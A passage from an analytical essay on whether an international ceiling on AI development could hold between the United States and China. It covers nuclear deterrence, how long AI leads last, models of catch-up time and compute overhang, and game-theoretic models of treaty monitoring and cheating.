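Better accuracy would also let an attacker use smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make some leaders more willing to attack. Missiles fired from submarines on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, leaving the victim little time to launch its own.

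Whether this would work depends on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the country building missiles can always add them for less than the other country spends to stop them. Pimpale supposes that AI reverses this by cutting the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. But that is a hundredfold fall, and the article forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, so a rival of similar wealth could keep up.

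The argument is even weaker under a ceiling, because it depends on one country having much better AI than the other. If both had reached the same ceiling, the rival's missiles, decoys and submarines would get cheaper too. A country with far more chips might still automate more of its defence industry, but its cost advantage would probably be smaller than in Pimpale's example.

Submarines may also be harder to find than the satellites suggest. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks almost all radar and radio waves, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Underwater drones have limited range and would need to patrol waters that the rival defends. The rival could jam their signals or broadcast recordings of submarines as decoys. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick,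 who thinks missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years.

The United States has had an advantage of this sort before. From the 1960s to the 1980s its navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But to disarm the Soviet Union, the United States would also have had to destroy its mobile launchers and silos at the same moment, and no American president tried.

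A rival with enough warning could find other ways to retaliate. Fearon suggests it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, hide weapons on the seabed or put missile submarines in lakes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defence.

The best reason to keep worrying is that these measures take time. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI sped up science, a country might be unable to modify such forces fast enough to fix newly discovered weaknesses. It also suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilising arms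 race.

A secure second-strike capability seems likely to survive AI below a ceiling, provided both countries can see the threat coming and spend enough to answer it. But a government that feared losing its deterrent might race even if the fear was mistaken. Pimpale expects worried governments to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning. They might also try to sabotage the leading country's AI projects.

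### A weapon that nobody has foreseen

AI might help scientists discover a new kind of weapon. It has already contributed to science through systems such as AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. To use such a weapon decisively, a country would have to test it, build enough of it and strike before the rival copied it or found a defence. The atomic bomb is a precedent, since the United States went from a scientific idea to a working weapon within a few years.

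But the bomb did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. While America was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949, Moscow tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. However, the United States had few bombs at first, whereas automated factories might produce a new weapon in much larger numbers.

Arguing about a weapon that nobody can describe is difficult. Fearon compares it to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go, and tries to set some limits. AI cannot break the laws of physics or predict an attack whose direction a general chooses by tossing a coin in private. It also cannot reliably estimate the chances that a plan will succeed if the plan has thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test. Fearon thinks a germ that harmed only one nation's people would probably be hard to make, because human genes and immune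 systems vary so much, though he does not dismiss the danger. He accepts that reliable mind control would defeat nuclear deterrence but considers it fanciful.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy are also sceptical that AI will end deterrence, but both allow for inventions that nobody can anticipate. Lalwani said a very rapid jump in AI capability "could really change the calculus", because a rival would have no time to respond. A ceiling well below automated AI research should prevent such a jump. Plan A's ceiling would prevent an intelligence explosion only as long as both countries obeyed the rules, and it would still allow billions of expert-level systems to do research for years. *Introducing Plan A* imagines them doing tens of billions of researcher-years of AI safety work. A country that secretly put even a small part of such an effort into weapons might find one that nobody had foreseen. That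 possibility is much harder to dismiss under Plan A than under the MIRI draft.

### Why a lead might not last

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the idea that the first country to reach a certain level of AI would dominate the rest. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A decisive advantage may require a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas people who favour racing often assume that at some level, a one-level lead is enough to overpower any rival.

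If that is right, a ceiling would help a great deal. It would stop the leader at, say, level 15 and let the follower catch up, so neither could build a 15-level lead. A difference in the number of copies could still matter, but both countries would have systems of the same quality.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion might open a large gap quickly. But they argue that the faster AI improved, the more likely its developers would be to lose control of it, in which case no country would have the advantage. They also doubt that a leader could keep rivals from stealing its systems. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, they put AI companies at about level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would reliably stop the best-resourced state attackers.

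They show the effect on racing with payoffs to each country. In their version of the usual argument for racing, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They reduce the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race because of the risk of catastrophe. Doubts about decisive advantage then reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when neither races.

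This weakens the case for racing less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. With these payoffs, a country that is certain its rival will hold back does equally well by racing or holding back. If it has any doubt, it does better by racing, since it would get 1 instead of 0 if the rival raced. But if a lead is less likely to be decisive, falling behind should also be less bad, and they leave that payoff at 0. Raising it to 1.5 would make holding back the better choice if the rival raced, and the two choices would still be equal if the rival held back. Anyone arguing that AI leads are not decisive therefore needs to convince governments that they could safely lose, as well as that winning would bring them less.

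The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race has no finish line and that its leader often helps the others catch up, which are reasons to think that losing would be temporary. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

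Developers can also train one model on the answers of another, a method called distillation. The American company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this to its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The accusation comes from a competitor, though Arbel and Tokson note that an earlier DeepSeek model often identified itself as ChatGPT.

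They acknowledge that leads in some technologies have lasted for decades. Examples include stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to print the finest circuits on chips. Their makers rely on factories, huge investments and practical knowledge that rivals cannot easily copy. A ban would stop competition in ideas for better AI, which spread quickly, and leave countries competing in chips, electricity and factories, which are slower to copy. A lead below the ceiling could therefore last longer than today's leads in AI models, even if it was less dangerous.

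Slow adoption limits the value of a lead in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of general-purpose technologies that armies were unlikely to turn AI into dominance quickly. Armies would still need large numbers of weapons, such as drones. Slow adoption gives the follower time to respond, but it can also protect the leader, because a country that copied a model would still have to learn how to use it.

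### A lead that wins only a regional war

A country can win a war without disarming its rival if the rival values what they are fighting over less than its own survival. China claims Taiwan, for example, and the United States might defend it, but neither would want to lose its own cities over it. A modest military lead could decide the outcome if both governments kept the fighting below the nuclear level. Fearon's auction would still apply, because the losing side could threaten to escalate, and he lists Taiwan among the disputes where states might care enough to take that risk.

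An essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, signed "Mateusz", distinguishes a decisive advantage from lesser ones. A country might become strong enough to win a war at a high cost, or to bargain from a better position, without being able to impose its will on others. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to achieve its aims there.

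Several routes that fail against a nuclear deterrent are more plausible in a regional war. Cyber attacks need to disrupt communications for only days or weeks, and better targeting needs to destroy enough ships, aircraft and bases, but not all of them. Fearon thinks that if China gained such AI first, it could disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. These forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He cites Azerbaijan's use of drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh as an example of an army gaining from early adoption.

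AI could also make an invasion harder. Attackers have to move and expose themselves, and Fearon suspects that better surveillance and firepower would help defenders more, as drones have helped Ukraine stop Russian advances. An invading force would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of sea to reach Taiwan. The United States and its partners could protect their missile launchers by spreading them out and keeping them moving. The relative gains would depend on how quickly each side put the new systems into service, so even a temporary lead of a year or two could matter.

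In the earlier Tullock example, a trusted ban cut each country's spending from 25 to 5, because it left only leadership in legal AI, worth 20, to compete for. Spending rises again if this leadership might be as decisive as superintelligence, just as it did when the countries doubted the ban. Each country spends 7 if both see a 10 per cent chance of this, and 15 if both see a 50 per cent chance. If both are certain of it, each spends 25, as it would without the ban. The country that expected to fall behind would also have a strong reason to leave the agreement.

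Suppose instead that a lead could win only a regional war, and that this raised the value of legal leadership from 20 to 40. Each country would then spend 10, twice what it would spend without that prize but far less than the 25 it would spend without a ban. It would also fear coming second less, because it could lose Taiwan or influence in Asia and still be an independent power.

Tan's model shows why that matters. It assumes that a country that falls behind in AI keeps nothing, so with the numbers given earlier, each country rushes to deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5. If the country that came second kept something worth *S*, then by the same comparison, going first would be better only if the prize *V* exceeded *S* by more than 12.5. With a prize of 40, neither country would gain by rushing if the one behind could expect to keep 27.5 or more.

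Competing for a regional advantage would also push both countries towards adopting AI. Once both had reached the ceiling, a country that wanted to win a war over Taiwan would gain most from more drones, better-protected networks and officers who had practised with the new systems. Little of that spending would reduce the time it needed to build AI above the ceiling.

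## How quickly a paused rival could cross the ceiling

Under a ceiling, the permitted level of AI could stay the same for years while both countries kept buying computing power and, under some proposals, kept discovering better methods that nobody was allowed to use. This stock of idle chips and methods is called an overhang. A country that broke the agreement could use all of it at once, so it would need fewer months to cross the ceiling than when it signed, even though its AI was no better than it had been then.

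How long a breakout takes depends on where the two countries have stopped. If one is behind, it first has to reach the level where the leader stopped, and the months this takes are its catch-up time. If both are already at the ceiling, the breakout time is how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and stops, while China carries on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, explains why China would probably take more than six months to draw level.

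A follower's own research adds a fixed amount, *a*, each month. The follower also learns from the leader, for example by copying its published methods or training on its models' answers. Gan calls this diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, the follower gains *a* + δ*G* a month on a leader that has stopped. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy and slows down until its progress comes only from its own research.

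If the gap is *G*₀ when the leader stops, then after *t* months it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time,

*T** = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*.

The ratio *u* compares what the follower gets from diffusion with what it gets from its own research at the moment the leader stops. The raw lead, meaning the number of months by which the follower trails while both are moving, is *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀). Dividing one by the other gives

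*T**/raw lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

A follower that learns nothing from the leader has a *u* of zero, and its catch-up time equals the raw lead. The more a follower depends on the leader, the longer its catch-up time is relative to the raw lead.

With a raw lead of six months and a *u* of 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress and closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month. The catch-up time is 12 months, twice the raw lead. If the gap starts at 100 units, the follower at first closes nearly 17 a month, a pace that would close the whole gap in six months. But after six months 31 units remain, and by the end the follower is closing only about 3.4 a month.

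Gan calculated *u*, rather than measuring it, from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. With the same catch-up time, diffusion would have to supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead were four months and 58 per cent if it were eight. The formula shows that the group's two figures are compatible, but not that either is right.

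### How large the American lead is

Estimates of the lead measure different things, which explains some of the disagreement between them.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 4–8 months (AI Futures Project, 2026) | How far China trails while both countries advance |
| About 12 months (AI Futures Project, 2026) | How long China would need if the United States halted |
| About 6 months (Scher and colleagues, 2025) | How long the nearest Chinese company would need if the United States halted |
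| 4 months (from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1) | How long one company took to release its own version of a new type of model |
| About 10 to 1 (shares assumed in Plan A) | American computing power for AI compared with China's |

The first two figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which argues that the United States has room to slow down on its own for a while. The group thinks China would need about a year because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. These are judgements, and the group does not explain how it reached them.

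Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months and the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year are for nearly the same event. Scher and colleagues may have taken the gap between American and Chinese models in 2025 and assumed that the follower would keep up its pace. If so, Gan's formula could explain most of the difference between the estimates. The o1 example is even narrower because it concerns a single method. Release dates are also weak evidence of what companies in either country have built but not released.

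Tom Davidson's essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, 2026) gives the shares of computing power before the deal as 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else.

These shares suggest that a year may be too long an estimate of the catch-up time. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a country with a tenth of America's chips should do research about 32 per cent as fast. But Gan's 12-month estimate assumes that the follower has only 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which corresponds to 1.7 per cent of its chips. With the same six-month lead, Gan finds that followers at 27 and 42 per cent of the leader's speed catch up in 9.1 and 7.6 months. If chips are a fair guide to how fast China can do research, it might need eight or nine months. Its research could be slower than its chips suggest,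 however, because Chinese companies may use a larger share of their chips to serve customers.

The United States could lengthen this time by making its work harder to copy or by restricting China's chips. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the original 12 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Gan leaves out the cost and feasibility of each measure, so the comparison does not show which is the better policy.

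Theft could also end the US lead abruptly. The AI Futures Project argues that a slower pace with better security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead at the levels of AI that matter most. That is plausible, but it depends on companies improving their security while they wait.

### How the time shrinks while both countries comply

The formula treats the follower's own research, *a*, as constant, but research gets faster as a country installs more chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Under the square-root rule, research speed then doubles every year.

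If both countries stop and keep their word, the gap between them does not change, and an inspector comparing their best systems would find nothing new. But the follower could close that gap faster the longer the pause lasts. After a year *a* has doubled, so *u* has halved from 3.9 to about 2, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about 8.2 months. After two years *u* is about 1 and the catch-up time is about 5.1 months.

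In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI improves, and the stock of chips keeps growing during the sprint. This model has no simple formula, so Gan calculated the results numerically, and they are close to those from the simple version. The last column covers the case in which neither country is ahead.

| Months both countries have complied | Catch-up time of a follower six months behind | Time for either of two equal rivals to make what was a year's progress at the start |
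|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 7.0 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 3.9 months |

These figures barely depend on how quickly AI would advance without a pause. Gan's main case assumes that going from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. Doubling that to 36 months raises the follower's last figure from 5.7 to 5.8. How fast countries add chips matters much more.

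The case of equal rivals is probably the better guide to a ceiling. In Gan's pause, both countries freeze where they are, so the follower stays behind. Under a ceiling, China could legally continue until it reached the line, and then neither country would be ahead. Gan measures the threat in this case by asking how long a secret programme would take to cover ground that would have taken Δ months when the pause began. After *d* months of compliance the answer is

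τ = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)e^(−γ*d*)],

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, about 5.8 per cent. The table uses a Δ of 12. The time falls faster than it does for a follower because neither country can learn from the other. All the progress has to come from a country's own research, which is the part that grows with chips.

A follower that overtakes a paused leader can still lose the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower starts a secret sprint at the beginning of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the end before restarting. The follower passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front and its own research is much slower. A breakout by the weaker country would therefore be dangerous mainly if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps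 for a cyber attack, while a breakout by the country with more chips would be harder to reverse.

How quickly a rival could break out also depends on the height of the ceiling. In these calculations, both countries stop at around the point where AI can automate software engineering. Gan assumes that AI at the top of the scale would make research ten times as fast with the same chips. Plan A would pause near that level, so a country sprinting from its ceiling would start with far better AI researchers. The MIRI draft would set a lower ceiling, so people would have to do much more of the work in a breakout.

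### Dry tinder

Plan A deliberately lets computing power grow while holding back better algorithms. Davidson argues that if the agreement failed, the chips accumulated under it would make an intelligence explosion much faster. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then builds large structures out of dry tinder to study it. He calls the analogy flawed, partly because he thinks the fire has to pass through the city eventually.

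He bases the numbers on the AI Futures Project's own estimates. In Plan A, computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. Growth then slows, but computing power increases about another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion would therefore run about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030 (5²), and about 600 times as fast in 2040 as in 2030 (5⁴ is 625).

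The effect is smaller under Gan's square-root rule, under which ten times the computing power makes research only about 3.2 times as fast at a given level of AI. The table applies both rules to a sprint that would have taken a year with 2030 chips.

| Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of sprint at 5 times the speed per tenfold increase | Length of sprint at 3.2 times the speed per tenfold increase |
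|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 73 days | 115 days |
| 100 times (2033) | 15 days | 37 days |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 14 hours | 4 days |

In 2033 sprint times under the two rules differ by about three weeks, which might determine whether the other country had time to respond. By 2040 the slower sprint takes six times as long as the faster one, but still less than a week, which would leave very little time. The 2040 figure is uncertain because the AI Futures Project gives a range for growth after 2034. Under the first rule, a sprint would be about 240 times as fast at the bottom of that range and about 1,600 times as fast at the top.

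More chips would also make a small hidden programme more dangerous. If a country could conceal 1 per cent of the world's computing power, a sprint on that share in 2030 would take about 25 years under the first rule. By 2033, 1 per cent would equal the whole world's stock in 2030, and the sprint would take a year. By 2040 it would take about 15 days. Inspectors could safely overlook a few chips at the start of the agreement, but not a decade later. Davidson adds that more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and software to attempt an explosion during the 2030s, so there would be more of them to watch.

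Banned algorithms could shorten a sprint further. Plan A would let companies research new algorithms if they published them, and an international consortium would then decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned ones almost at once. If they made each chip ten times as productive, the 15-day sprint of 2033 would take about three days. Every country could read the same papers, so whichever moved first would have the advantage.

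The eventual size of this second overhang is hard to guess. A participant in the forum discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thought that sudden breakthroughs that need far less computing power than the leading systems use have been rare. But the forbidden methods might be ordinary improvements that added up over ten years.

Plan A's designers accept much of the criticism. The AI Futures Project writes that international agreements can "produce more dry tinder" than a pause by one country, and says it therefore proposed threatening to destroy a cheat's data centres. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* acknowledges that chips kept away from dangerous research could be "quickly redirected" if the rules broke down, and mentions a version that would limit chips instead of algorithms.

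Plan A would reduce the American lead as well. According to Davidson, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 per cent, so the American advantage would fall from ten to one to less than two to one. China would also catch up in algorithms, because companies would have to publish theirs. In Gan's model, a follower that has half the leader's computing power and keeps pace entirely through its own research needs six months to close a six-month gap, or 1.7 months after two years of compliance.

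Davidson is still broadly sympathetic to Plan A, and thinks the harm from dry tinder depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could create the danger the agreement was meant to avert.

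### Whether more chips would make a sprint that fast

A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong objected that a year of progress could not shrink to a day, because some steps have to happen one after another. If researchers must wait a week to learn whether an attempt has worked, extra chips let them make more attempts that week but do not bring the results sooner.

Even a small amount of unavoidable waiting would limit how much a sprint could be shortened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one-year sprint consists of ten months of work that chips can speed up and two months of waiting. In 2033, a 25-fold increase in speed would cut the ten months to 12 days, but the whole sprint would still take about two and a half months. In 2040 it would still take two months. Gan's rule would give three months in 2033 and just over two in 2040, so it would hardly matter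 which rule was right. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the part of a task nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole task can go.

Nobody knows how much of AI research is like this. Another reader argued that much of it is for current systems, which acquire difficult new skills only through retraining. On this view, AI that produced ideas 100 times faster than people would not do research 100 times faster, because it would still have to wait to learn from the results. A third replied that AI is already good enough at technical work to possibly design a successor without this limitation. Ambitious AI could perhaps also find ways to avoid some of the waiting, though it would have to get those right without much practice.

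A country that had spent ten years accumulating chips would have removed much of the shortage of computing power for experiments. The growing stock of chips under Plan A is therefore a bigger concern for someone who doubts an intelligence explosion because experiments need chips than for someone who doubts it because experiments take time.

It is also possible that better software would not lead to ever faster progress. Economists use *r* for the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

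Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that there is a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last. At 3.6 it takes about 39 per cent less, and at 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long. The median is close enough to 1 that a modest overestimate would mean progress slows instead of accelerating. The paper also estimates that software could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, equivalent to about 6 to 16 years of recent progress, but says this involves "a fair amount of guesswork". Forethought also published Davidson's essay, so the two are not independent.

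A weak software loop would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out that AI could also improve chip design and then the factories that make the chips. These loops would take longer, since someone has to build and install the equipment, and new factories would be easier for a rival to spot than new software.

Forecasts of how long the sprint would take without extra chips vary just as widely. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the stretch from automated software engineering to AI better than any human expert, but a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 3.6 years, or in some versions more than 15.5 years. If the sprint would take five years without extra chips, 100 times the computing power would cut that to about 73 days under the AI Futures Project's rule and six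 months under Gan's, with no allowance for waiting. With 10,000 times the computing power, it would take three days under the first rule and 18 days under the second. Slow progress today would give the other country useful extra time in the early 2030s but much less by 2040, unless part of the work could not be sped up.

The reader who doubted that current AI could start an intelligence explosion still thought the chips were the real danger. Human researchers might eventually discover a better approach, with or without help from AI, and could then run it on whatever hardware already existed. Even a government that disbelieved every forecast of an intelligence explosion could therefore have reason to be alarmed by its rival's growing stock of chips.

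## Whether monitoring and retaliation can deter a secret sprint

If one country sprints in secret while the other keeps to the ceiling, the compliant country has to find out in time and respond. It could restart its own programme, sabotage its rival's, or destroy the data centres its rival depends on. The threat alone might be enough, since a government that expects a response has less reason to cheat. But the threat works only if monitoring is good enough and the government making it would carry it out.

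### Why each country is tempted to cheat

Gan modelled a game between two governments in which a paused follower needs less and less time to catch up. At a review date, each government chooses either to keep pausing or to advance in secret. Each values its own survival at 1 and control over the technology at a further 4, and they split the 4 equally unless one breaks out alone. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both values is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

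| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and its rival never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although mutual restraint would have given them 2.5. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs were more favourable to an agreement, because they made mutual restraint the best outcome of all. The governments in Gan's model would cheat if they were sure of getting away with it, so trust alone cannot hold them to an agreement.

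### How much monitoring deters a cheat

The two governments can agree on a level of monitoring, *m*, which is the average number of findings per month that would expose a cheat. If *m* is 0.05, a cheat would be exposed after about 20 months on average. A finding helps only if it arrives within the response window, *w*. If it does, the honest country restarts its programme, and both countries end up in the race.

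The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheat that escapes detection gets the breakout payoff, *T*, and one that does not gets the race payoff, *R*. Complying is at least as good as cheating when the cooperation payoff, *C*, is no smaller than the average of these two, weighted by their chances. Rearranging gives

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

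With the payoffs in the table, the temptation to break out, ξ, is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so *m* has to be at least 0.032 per month, or about one finding every 31 months.

A country that cheated would then have only a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a successful breakout leaves a country just 0.7 better off than cooperating, while a failed one leaves it 1.5 worse off.

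Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both governments to accept it. Gan assumes that each pays a cost η of 27 for every unit of *m*. A government will sign only if cooperation, after paying for the monitoring, still beats an open race, so

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η.

Here the limit is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

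Even with the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To catch a cheat 95 per cent of the time in a 12-month window, *m* would have to be 0.25, which would reduce each country's payoff by 6.7, more than twice what cooperation is worth. The most monitoring either country would accept gives a 49 per cent chance of catching a cheat at the start of the pause. The agreement therefore relies on both governments weighing the odds as coolly as Gan does. A government that overrated its ability to keep a secret, or valued control more highly than Gan assumes, might cheat anyway.

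### When monitoring becomes too expensive

The response window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Deterring a cheat therefore takes more monitoring each month, but the amount the two governments are willing to spend on it stays the same.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Cooperation payoff after paying for monitoring |
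|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement no longer holds after month 18.9, when the window falls to the critical 6.9 months, even though neither country has cheated or improved its AI by then. Racing is worth 1.0 to each government, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for adequate monitoring.

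The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, the critical window is about 3.4 months and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. After that, a cheating country could not catch up before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36. At double the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than they have even on the first day, so they never reach an agreement.

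Slow reactions matter nearly as much. If the honest country needs one month to restart after a finding, cooperation lasts until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9. If chips double every three months instead of every six, cooperation also ends at month 10.9. An inspection system that was good enough when the treaty was signed would become inadequate unless someone improved it. Taking ten months to detect cheating would leave time to respond at the start of the pause but not a year into it.

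### Why near-equals have less time

In Gan's main example, the follower depends heavily on copying, so it is slow to catch a leader that has stopped. Rivals that are closer together have shorter windows, as the next table shows. If two countries are level, one that cheats takes the lead as soon as it starts, so Gan has to choose how long a lead must be to be decisive.

| The two countries when the pause begins | Response window at the start (months) | Cooperation lasts until |
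|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, own research at 13% of the leader's speed (main example) | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| The same lag, 27% | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
| The same lag, 42% | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| The same lag, 100% | 4.4 | never |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | month 12.4 |
| Level, and a 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | month 5.7 |
| Level, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | never |

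If China does research at about 32 per cent of American speed, as its share of chips suggests, cooperation would last between two and a half and eight months, much shorter than the same model's headline figure of 18.9 months.

Cheaper monitoring could make deterrence work in some of these cases. If monitoring cost half as much, the leader would have enough time at the start even against a follower six months behind with equal computing power.

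A ceiling would tend to make the countries alike, and Plan A would also narrow the gap in chips. The two rivals it describes would be more like those in the bottom half of the table than those in the top half.

Unequal expectations also shorten the agreement. If the leader expected to win 55 per cent of the control in an open race and the follower 45 per cent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. Cooperation would then last until month 10.8. With a 60–40 split, it would last until month 2.9.

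### How far to trust the result

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. The arithmetic of the game is easy to check by hand, but most of the inputs are invented. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and treats the dates as illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

The threat also depends on what counts as a successful breakout. In Gan's main example, a follower succeeds as soon as it passes the leader's frozen level, even though the leader can restart and still finish first in the simulations. If only the final winner gained anything, the follower would have little reason to break out. The greater threat would then come from the leader, whose response window Gan assumes to be 12 months in that example.

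The threat to restart may also fail to deter, because a rival will believe it only if a government that discovers cheating would rather race than wait. In the model's invented payoffs it would, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But the AI Futures Project scenario on which Gan based the model has a far higher risk, an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that risk, the share of control a country could recover by racing would be worth only 0.4 (a 20 per cent chance of surviving with a share worth 2), less than the extra 0.6 it would spend on development. The honest country would rather wait, so even perfect monitoring would not deter cheating.

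In this version, safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat of retaliation becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive. In a much milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the start. But avoiding a race is then worth less, so governments stop paying for adequate monitoring almost at once. The agreement works best at intermediate levels of danger, and nobody knows how dangerous a race would be.

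Some of Gan's simplifications make an agreement look easier than it would be. In the game, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. However, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that governments often refuse arms control because the inspections needed to check compliance would reveal too much. Even when both conditions hold, the two countries may still race, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. On the other hand, the game covers only one round of decisions. Governments that expected to deal with each other for decades would have more to lose by cheating, and better inspection technology could arrive during the pause.

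### When progress stays hidden for a while

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies delayed observation differently. Its model has two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once the more advanced firm goes beyond that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

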